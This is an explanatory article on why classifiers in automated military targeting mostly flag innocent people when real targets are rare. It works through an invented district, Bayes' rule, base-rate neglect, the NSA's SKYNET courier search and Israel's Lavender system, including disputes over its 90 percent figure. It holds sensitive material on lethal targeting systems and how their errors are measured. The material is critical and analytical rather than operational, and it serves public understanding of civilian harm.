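# Low base rates and irreversible action in automated targeting

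## How targets are nominated and how classifier errors are counted

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, identify or attack military targets. It includes programs that sort surveillance data and suggest what to strike, and weapons that select an object and attack it with no further human input. Most such software contains a classifier, a program that assigns each case (a person, a vehicle, a patch of an image) to a category, here "target" or "non-target".

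Armed forces often use classifiers where real targets are scarce, for instance to find a handful of missile launchers in a province or a few dozen fighters in a city. The base rate, which is the share of all examined people or objects that are targets, can be far below one percent in such searches. The harm from a classifier's mistake depends on how the classifier is used. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment card can unblock it the same afternoon, but an air force that bombs the wrong house cannot undo the deaths of the people inside, even if it investigates, apologises and pays compensation.

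### From sensor data to a strike

*Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), a U.S. Air Force instruction for flying units, uses "target" for any entity that performs a function for the enemy and that planners are considering for engagement. A candidate can therefore be called a target before anyone has confirmed it. Counting errors requires a narrower definition, in which a target is a person or object that really is what the searchers are looking for. Everyone and everything else is a non-target, even if listed as a target.

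In an invented case, an army is looking for ten members of an armed group among the 10,000 adults of a district. One of these adults is a delivery driver who has no connection to the group.

The army first collects phone records, drone video and intercepted messages. The driver's phone repeatedly turns up near the phone of a known member, because the member lives on the delivery route. A model then compares each adult's data with that of known members and outputs a score that rises with the resemblance. If the driver scores 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, the driver ranks above somebody with 0.60, but the score does not by itself mean a 91 percent chance of membership.

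The driver has a score but has not yet been labelled a target. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition (software that locates and classifies military objects in sensor data), treats a score of this kind as a soft decision, a degree of "targetness". The system turns it into a hard decision by labelling a case a target if its score is above a threshold. Somebody chose that threshold without this driver in mind, perhaps weeks earlier. If they had set it at 0.95 instead of, say, 0.90, the system would not have labelled the driver a target.

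A labelled candidate is then nominated as a target. The U.S. armed forces publish much of their procedure, so it serves as the example from here on. According to the 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a candidate passes through two checks. In vetting, intelligence specialists verify the quality of the information behind it. In validation, staff check whether it still matters to the enemy system under attack and whether striking it would comply with the law of war. Staff then enter the candidate on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list, and rank the targets in a single list that goes to the commander for approval. Units receive their orders, and crews plan the mission, fly it and release a weapon. Assessment may well reveal that the driver was wrongly labelled, but it happens only after the strike.

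The U.S. Air Force issued a revised version of this doctrine on 1 May 2026. Its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists the changes, including new requirements for mitigating civilian harm. The June 2026 instruction for flying units keeps the same six-phase cycle, from the commander's objectives to combat assessment.

The process described above is deliberate targeting, which is used for targets that planners know of in time to schedule. Targets that emerge later go through dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force notes that crews may have to complete all of these steps within minutes, and that carrying out steps simultaneously may help. When the aircraft that detects something is also armed, finding and fixing can nearly merge, and the attack may follow without lengthy coordination and approval. The checks remain in principle, but there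 is much less time to make them.

Dynamic targeting also depends on positive identification, which the same doctrine describes as observation and analysis of a target's characteristics: how it looks, what it emits, and whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe query. This suits tanks and aircraft, but the driver's case is harder because membership of an armed group is not visible from above. The doctrine separates physical characteristics, which sensors can pick up, from functional ones (what the target does for the enemy), and says that establishing the functional ones can involve speculation and a long run of inference. A person who verifies the driver's nomination can correctly confirm the phone, the van and the house, and still be wrong about whether the driver belongs to an armed group.

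In a manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, acknowledge that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Aftergood (2016) publicised the manual in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

### Three ways to connect a label to a weapon

How much the driver's label matters depends on what must happen before the weapon fires. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. It helps to distinguish three arrangements when counting errors.

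A decision support system is software that proposes targets or actions while a person formally decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch how one might work. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. An analyst picks an entry and requests strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already nearby, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of escape against the added risk to bystanders. The strike goes ahead only if the commander approves it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the system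 has already shaped the choice by the time a human sees it. The objection has merit because the analyst sees only a short list with a number beside each name, not the 10,000 people it was drawn from.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the American military runs one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in every combatant command. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used a range of AI tools to manage data and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of these targets long in advance, so the figure measures the pace of the attacks, not the time anyone spent checking a target. Still, that pace helps explain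 the worry that Oliverio (2026) reported from a hearing in Washington that September, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

When an automatic weapon operates under human supervision, the classifier's label starts an attack that proceeds by default unless a person stops it in time. If the supervisor is distracted, or cannot tell in the seconds available that a van labelled as a target is not one, the attack goes ahead.

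In the remaining arrangement, the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, and the classifier's label triggers the attack. The last human decision is to switch the weapon on. The person who makes it may know the area and the kind of target, but has never heard of the driver. The threshold set in the software then determines whether the weapon attacks, a decision that elsewhere depends on a commander's approval.

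The United States puts both kinds of automatic weapon under one definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons whose operators can override them. Lundgren and Wood point out that this is broad enough to include missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines. The landmine is a useful limiting case of a classifier, since its only data are the pressure on a plate, its threshold is a weight, and its label is the explosion.

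American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the supposed "human in the loop" requirement does not exist. The Department of Defense requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not to decision support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress. That may change. President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and a bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI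 is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that a military targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 allows AI a larger role in designating targets.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the software flags nine of the ten members in the district and 100 people who are not members, including the driver. Each of the 10,000 adults falls into one of four cells.

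| | Flagged as target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a target | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Really a non-target | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Filling in such a table requires knowing who really belongs to the group. We can assume that knowledge in an invented example, but an army in the field lacks it, which is why it needs the software.

The base rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases, targets and non-targets together, that the system labels correctly. The system correctly flagged 9 members and correctly did not flag 9,890 other people, so its accuracy is 9,899 out of 10,000, or 99.0 percent.

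*Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that the system flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. Engineers in target recognition call it the probability of detection. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-targets that the system flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or 1.0 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real targets. The system flags 109 people and 9 of them are members, so precision is 8.3 percent.

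The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both calculations include the same 100 wrongly flagged non-targets. The system flags only one non-target in a hundred, but about 92 percent of the people it flags are non-targets. An officer who hears "one percent false positives" and concludes that a flagged person is 99 percent certain to be a target has divided by the 9,990 non-targets in the district instead of the 109 people on the list.

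Images pose a further difficulty because a stretch of desert has no natural number of non-targets. Engineers often cut the image into tiles the size of a typical target and count those, a method that *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes as imprecise. Alternatively, they report false alarms per square kilometre, per image frame or per hour, none of which converts directly into the share of non-targets that the system flags.

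A program that flags nobody would be right about all 9,990 non-targets and wrong about the ten members, so its accuracy would be 99.9 percent. The system that found nine of the members has an accuracy of 99.0 percent, because it makes 101 errors rather than 10. But the program that flags nobody has a sensitivity of zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no flags to check. It scores higher on accuracy because non-targets are nearly the whole population, and because accuracy counts a missed fighter and a wrongly flagged driver as one error each, as though they were equally serious.

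Sensitivity has the opposite weakness. A program that flags all 10,000 people finds every member, but its precision is only the base rate, 0.1 percent. Similarly, image software that reports a detection at every pixel misses nothing. Sensitivity therefore means little without the false positive rate or the precision.

The figures also depend on the threshold, which is 0.90 here. If the army lowered it, the software might flag the tenth member and would probably flag more non-members too. Raising it to 0.95 would exclude the driver, but the software might also miss some of the nine members it now flags.

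A commander with the driver's name on a list most needs to know the list's precision, the share of people on it who are members. An adult picked at random from the district has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a member, while an adult on the list has a 9 in 109 chance, or about 1 in 12. The label is very informative, since it raises the chance more than eightyfold, but an army that struck everyone on the list would still kill about eleven non-members for every member. A 1 in 12 chance might be enough to justify watching someone's house, which would bring in more evidence at the risk that a real member slips away. A strike cannot be reversed, so it raises the questions of how sure a commander must be before ordering one and whether a machine's label, even with the checks that follow it, can make anyone that sure.

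## Why an accurate classifier mostly flags the wrong people when targets are rare

In the invented district, 9 of the 109 people on the list belonged to the armed group. That count holds only for that district. A general rule is easier to state in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. An adult picked at random from the district has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a member, so the odds of membership are 1 to 999.

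### Odds before and after a flag

Suppose a system examines N people. It flags N × base rate × sensitivity targets, and N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate non-targets. Dividing the flagged targets by the flagged non-targets gives the odds that a flagged person is a target. N cancels out, which leaves:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, written in odds form. Sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more likely a target is to be flagged than a non-target. In the district it is 90 percent divided by 1 percent, or 90. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives 90 to 999, or about 9 to 100, which is a precision of about 9 in 109.

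Engineers can raise the likelihood ratio by building a better classifier, but this doesn't change the odds before the flag, which depend on how many fighters live in the area. The same software can therefore produce a good list in one place and a useless one in another. The table shows precision for a system that finds 90 percent of targets, at three false positive rates. Its last column gives the highest false positive rate at which nine out of ten flags would still be correct.

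| Base rate | Precision if 1 in 100 non-targets is flagged | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 100,000 | Highest false positive rate for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% | 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99.9% | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 98.9% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% | about 1 in 1 million |

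As a rough rule from the table, a little under half of the flags are correct when the false positive rate equals the base rate, and about one in twelve is correct when the false positive rate is ten times the base rate.

### How low the false positive rate must be

An army can also start from the precision it wants and work backwards. Solving the odds formula for the false positive rate gives a ceiling:

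highest false positive rate = sensitivity × odds before the flag × (1 − wanted precision) ÷ wanted precision

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a population of one million contains 100 targets, and a system with 90 percent sensitivity flags 90 of them. For 90 percent precision, meaning that nine tenths of the people flagged are targets, the system can wrongly flag only 10 of the 999,900 non-targets, or about 1 in 100,000.

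Finding more of the targets barely relaxes this limit. A system that found all 100 would be allowed 11 false flags instead of 10. Requiring higher precision tightens the limit sharply, to about 1 in 1.1 million for a precision of 99 percent. Checking that a classifier meets such a standard takes a lot of data. If testers run it on 300,000 known non-targets and see no false flags, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000.

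Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* shows the same limit in computer security. Its example is a small office network in 2000 that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of the intrusions, the share of real alarms drops only to 58 percent. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

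Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies in that example are assumptions, and also compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the requirement, though it was unclear how well they would do outside the tests. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reported only slight improvement in detectors that do not rely on the signatures of known attacks. Erbacher, of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, also estimated the staff needed to check false alarms. A large network with about 120 million data packets an hour and false alarms on 0.37 percent of them produces some 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about twelve an hour, so clearing them would take roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher notes that grouping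 packets into sessions would shrink the number, but it is hard to see how a "human check" could mean much at anything like that volume.

### Why people overlook the base rate

The arithmetic is short, but most people get it wrong because they judge a case by the evidence about it and disregard how common such cases are. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect.

In a classic experiment, Kahneman and Tversky (1973, *On the Psychology of Prediction*) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the change in mix should multiply the odds by 5.4, so a description rated at 50 percent by the first group should get about 84 percent from the second. The average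 estimates were 50 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second.

When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man without describing him, participants used the mix correctly and answered 30 or 70 percent. But when they read a description of a capable and well-liked man named Dick, which gave no clue to his profession, both groups answered 50 percent. They ignored the base rate once they had a description, even a useless one. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, in this case by how much Dick seems like an engineer.

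That explanation is troubling for automated targeting, because a score such as the delivery driver's 0.91 itself measures resemblance, and the analyst may be tempted to rely on it alone.

Base-rate problems are easier to solve when the facts are given as counts of people. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine a doctor who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. The chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease is therefore 8 in 103. The doctor needs only the 8 and the 95 because those counts already reflect the base rate. With percentages, the doctor would have to combine three probabilities using several multiplications and a division. In a later experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 8 percent of physicians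 came close to the right answer on a breast cancer problem given in percentages, compared with 46 percent when it was given in counts.

Most people still fail when these problems are stated in counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), a review of the field, cites pooled estimates that about 4 percent of people solve them in percentages and about 24 percent in counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then became confused. Training and diagrams also improve results, according to Fenwick and colleagues, and *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that training helped members of the profession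 that matters most here. However, none of these aids works unless somebody knows roughly how many targets there are.

### SKYNET, a search for couriers among 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried a search of this kind in Pakistan. It used phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers, who carry messages by hand so that the group's leaders can stay off the phone. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of slides about the work. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them, and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces them.

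The team had seven phone identities it attributed to known couriers. It described each phone by 80 features of its use and movement, such as the number of cell towers the phone connected to and the volume of incoming calls. For comparison, it sampled 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. It then held back one courier phone at a time, trained a classifier to tell the other six from ordinary phones, and checked whether the classifier could find the seventh.

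The NSA reported its false positive rates at a threshold that misses half of the couriers. At that threshold, the better version of a simple detector that compared each phone with the average courier wrongly flagged 20 percent of ordinary phones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18 percent. To get more training examples, the team then searched NSA reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these examples lowered the false positive rate to 0.008 percent, or 1 in 12,500.

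A classifier that catches 50 percent of couriers and wrongly flags only 0.008 percent of other phones is superb compared with most classifiers. Its likelihood ratio is 50 percent divided by 0.008 percent, so a flag multiplies the odds that a phone belongs to a courier by 6,250. But the NSA was scanning about 55 million phones. The classifier would wrongly flag about 4,400 of them at a false positive rate of 0.008 percent, and about 99,000 at 0.18 percent.

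Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knew. If there were 1,000 among the 55 million phones, the better classifier would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 other people, for a precision of 10 percent. If there were 100, precision would be about 1 percent. Half of the flags would be right only if there were at least 8,800 couriers in Pakistan. With 100 couriers, 90 percent precision would require a false positive rate of no more than about 1 in 10 million, and the NSA's best result was some 800 times higher.

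The rates rest on little evidence. The false positive rate of 0.008 percent comes from eight flagged phones in a sample of 100,000. The miss rate comes from seven phones, and a classifier that finds three or four out of seven could have a true sensitivity anywhere between about 10 and 90 percent. The false positive rate may be overstated, because if any of the 100,000 random phones belonged to a courier, flagging it would have counted as an error.

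In the slides, the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore went to one that the NSA attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA correctly labelled Zaidan as an Al Jazeera employee, and also as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) offers Zaidan's frequent reporting trips to conflict areas as an ordinary explanation for the score. A reporter who meets militants moves much as a courier does. False positives of this kind fall on people whose work makes them look like targets in the data, as the delivery driver's did, rather than on people at random.

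### The dispute over what SKYNET did

In February 2016, the technology site Ars Technica used the slides to make a much graver accusation, that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. According to Privacy International's summary, *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, American drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, the US government had classed most of them as extremists, and the method that might have picked them out was unsound. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Nextgov repeated the estimate that the program might have mislabelled about 99,000 people.

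According to Nextgov, Ball's main objection was that the NSA seemed to have tested the classifier on the same records it was trained on. This is not quite right for the seven couriers, since the team held each phone out of training before testing on it. Ball made a milder criticism to SC Magazine that holds up better. He said that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Seven phones are too few to show what couriers in general look like. The NSA had selected the extra numbers partly for their travel patterns, so a classifier trained on them would tend to find more people who travel that way, whether or not they carry messages.

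The accusation that the program led to deaths is far weaker than the criticism of the statistics. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that couriers were valuable as leads. American intelligence had found Osama bin Laden by following one, and an agency that kills a courier loses the trail. The NSA described its results as "preliminary" and wrote that much remained to be done. Nothing in the slides shows that anyone fed the output into a list of people to kill. A second NSA presentation, also from The Intercept, lists the courier models as one item among many, alongside signs such as frequent SIM card changes, and includes a separate step called "Analytic Triage".

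The death toll is further evidence that the United States did not strike everyone on the NSA's list, whatever the agency did with it. Even the lower figure of 4,400 false flags exceeds the highest estimate of everyone killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004, eight years before the slides.

Robbins added to the confusion by giving a different number of false flags, about 15,000, after applying the same false positive rate of 0.008 percent to Pakistan's whole population of about 182 million. But the NSA scanned 55 million phones and could not flag anyone whose phone was not among them, so the correct number is 4,400. The figure of 99,000 uses the right number of phones but the false positive rate of the earlier classifier, before the NSA added training data. Robbins still agreed that a kill list drawn up on this basis would be terrible.

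That leaves the possibility that SKYNET influenced strikes without deciding them, which seems the fairest reading. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program alone selected targets, and much more likely that analysts, drone crews and commanders used such analysis as one of several sources. It adds that outsiders cannot know how much weight the results carried without more openness about the drone programme. The evidence does not show that SKYNET killed anyone, but a high score may have helped put under suspicion someone who later died in a strike.

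### Reading only the top of the list

Defenders of such a system will object that these totals matter little because analysts do not act on every flag. Analysts sort phones by score and work down from the highest until they run out of time, so no one would ever look at most of the 4,400 wrongly flagged people.

The objection is right about how agencies work, and it refutes the larger claims about SKYNET. But taking the top 500 scores is the same as raising the threshold until only 500 phones remain above it, so the odds formula applies to those 500 just as it does to the longer list. Precision should improve, with some loss of sensitivity, because the highest scores usually reflect the strongest evidence. The agency has to measure how much precision improves. If only 100 couriers exist, even a perfect ranking cannot make a list of 500 names more than 20 percent correct.

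The NSA checked the 500 highest-scoring phones and found that 21 were "tasked", meaning that the agency already had them under surveillance. Picking 500 phones at random would have produced 0.64 on average. Six of the top 100 were tasked, 46 times the 0.13 expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track, and the classifier had clearly learned something about whom the NSA found interesting.

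However, a phone under surveillance did not necessarily belong to a courier. The chance figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the agency was already watching about one phone in 780, or roughly 70,000 of the 55 million, far more than any plausible number of couriers. Some of the 21 may also have been among the numbers the NSA had taken from its own reports to train the classifier, in which case the classifier was partly finding its own training examples. Some of the other 479 phones may have belonged to undiscovered couriers and the rest to people like Zaidan. The team noted that many had "interesting travel patterns", but it had built the classifier to look for such patterns.

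A ranking that looks good in a test also gets worse as the search grows. The NSA tested how high its classifier ranked hidden couriers among 100,000 phones by averaging the reciprocals of their ranks, so first place counted as 1 and tenth place as 1/10. The average was about 1/10. If a courier ranked tenth, behind nine ordinary phones, then in a search of 55 million phones, 550 times as many, about 5,000 ordinary phones would outrank the same courier, who would be nowhere near the top 500. The extra training data that greatly reduced the false positive rate slightly worsened this average, from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

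A list like the NSA's may still be useful for surveillance. Suppose that the 21 phones really did belong to couriers and that the other 479 did not. An analyst who watched all 500 would find a courier for about every 24 phones, whereas a random search might have to cover tens of thousands to find one. A strike would require more evidence, because the odds that a given phone on the list belonged to a courier would be only 21 to 479. To reach a precision of 90 percent, analysts would need further evidence about 200 times more probable for a courier than for anyone else on the list, and the phone records that put Zaidan near the top could not provide that evidence.

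## What a reported accuracy figure measures

The NSA's slides show how the team chose its test phones and what share of couriers the classifier missed at the chosen threshold, so outsiders could estimate what the search would produce. Armed forces rarely release that much detail. The public usually gets a single percentage, called "accuracy" regardless of what it measures. To interpret it, readers need to know which cases the testers sampled, who decided the true labels, what threshold the system used, and where the test took place.

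The most disputed figure of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for finding members of armed groups in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, revealed it in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had previously bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each one's identity. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

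Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the systems, reported that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address and phone number could raise a person's rating. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

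About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale, without requiring them to find out why the system had selected anyone.

### Lavender's 90 percent is a precision

The staff sampled only people whom Lavender had already flagged, so their 90 percent is the precision, the share of flagged cases that were right. Precision already reflects the base rate.

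Someone who knows that rare targets produce many false alarms may misread the 90 percent as the system's success rate on members and non-members alike. Combined with a base rate of, say, 1 percent, that reading gives a precision of about 8 percent. But software with those error rates would have flagged about 248,000 people in Gaza, nearly seven times as many as the officers reported.

| | Misread as 90% success on everyone, with a 1% base rate | Read as precision |
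|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 248,400 | 37,000 |
| Non-targets among them | 227,700 | 3,700 |
| False positive rate | 10% | about 0.16% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 90% |

On the correct reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Across Gaza's population, that is a false positive rate near 0.2 percent, or about one non-target in 600. Counting a different population changes this rate but not the number of people wrongly listed. If only adult men, perhaps a quarter of the population, had any real chance of a high rating, the rate among them would be about 0.7 percent.

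The sample cannot be used to estimate Lavender's sensitivity, because nobody checked the people it had not flagged, but the accuracy figure can be checked for consistency with the base rate. If 90 percent of a list of 37,000 was correct, at least 33,300 people in Gaza, or about 1.4 percent of residents, must have met the checkers' definition of a member. If only 1 percent of residents met it, there were 23,000 members, and a list of 37,000 could have been at most 62 percent correct. The accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on how the checkers defined a member.

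### How the real share of errors could have been higher

Sample size is the least serious problem. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. The two ends of that range differ by about 2,500 people, but the general conclusion is the same at either end.

The definition of a member could matter more. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers as well as fighters. Abraham describes the check as one of "affiliation with Hamas", yet treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside its military wing, which is only part of Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. A system trained on such people will flag more of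 them, and a checker using the same loose definition will mark them as correct. If one in ten of the "correct" cases were such a civilian employee, precision would be 81 percent, and the number of people wrongly on the list would rise from 3,700 to about 7,000.

It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used. If they looked at the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as successes.

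Precision measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one, because the evidence against the people added is weaker. In a hypothetical case, a list of 20,000 people with a precision of 90 percent contains 2,000 errors. If the army lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 percent are members, precision falls to 76 percent and the list contains 8,800 errors. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked "at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from above to supply more. B. also said that the size of the list changed all the time, and that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to produce police officers and civil defence staff as targets. Abraham does not report the threshold at which the staff took their sample, so the estimate of 3,700 assumes that precision did not fall as the list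 grew.

Conditions on the ground also changed as families fled, lost phones and lent them to one another. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from members who had passed a phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists this as a general hazard, since a classifier loses accuracy when the world, or the definition of a combatant, no longer matches the data used to build and test it.

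Human review might have caught some of these errors, but B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the voice on the phone was a man's. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake. This check cannot identify a man who was wrongly flagged because of a phone he inherited. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, and that at the start of the war the army cut the number of human intelligence sources required for a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that some units attacked with no corroboration. The two accounts may describe different units or different weeks. Measuring how much human review helps in general would require experiments.

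B. still defended the system, and trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is serious because the system should be compared with the people who would otherwise have chosen the targets. Settling it would have required giving human analysts the same cases and counting their errors too, but Abraham's sources mention no such test.

Even if precision were 90 percent, the share of strikes that killed the intended person could be lower. Several officers told Abraham that the army bombed houses hours after the software had placed a target there, and that the target had sometimes left by then. Precision also doesn't count the other people in the house. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, so most of the civilians who died in such strikes could have been bystanders rather than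 false positives.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. According to Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IDF also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

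Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two accounts are largely compatible. The army describes what the tools were for and how officers should use them, while the anonymous officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that Elliott gets targeting procedure wrong and accepts unnamed sources far too readily.

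Cox's warning about unnamed sources applies to the 90 percent and 20-second figures, which come entirely from such sources. It applies much less to the claim that people are given a rating. Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The speaker said that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. That is hard to reconcile with a denial that the army tries to predict who is a terrorist, though the speaker also insisted that people make the final decision.

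Later publications also describe haste. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published about nine months into the war, judged that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. Ben Daniel's +972 article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argued that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Ajansı's summary of that article, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), says that the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck in the first 48 hours and that the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000. If so, the pressure that B. described began with the prime minister. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis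 that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. These sources cannot replace the original sample, which nobody outside the army can re-examine.

### Confidence and calibration

Lavender's rating from 1 to 100 looks like a percentage, and The Washington Post calls it a percentage score. But a rating of 90 means a 90 percent chance of membership only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers check this by collecting all the cases to which the system gave about 90 percent and counting how many it got right, which should be about nine in ten. They then do the same at 80 percent, 70 percent and so on.

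*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well at first, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When it then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence was 90 percent.

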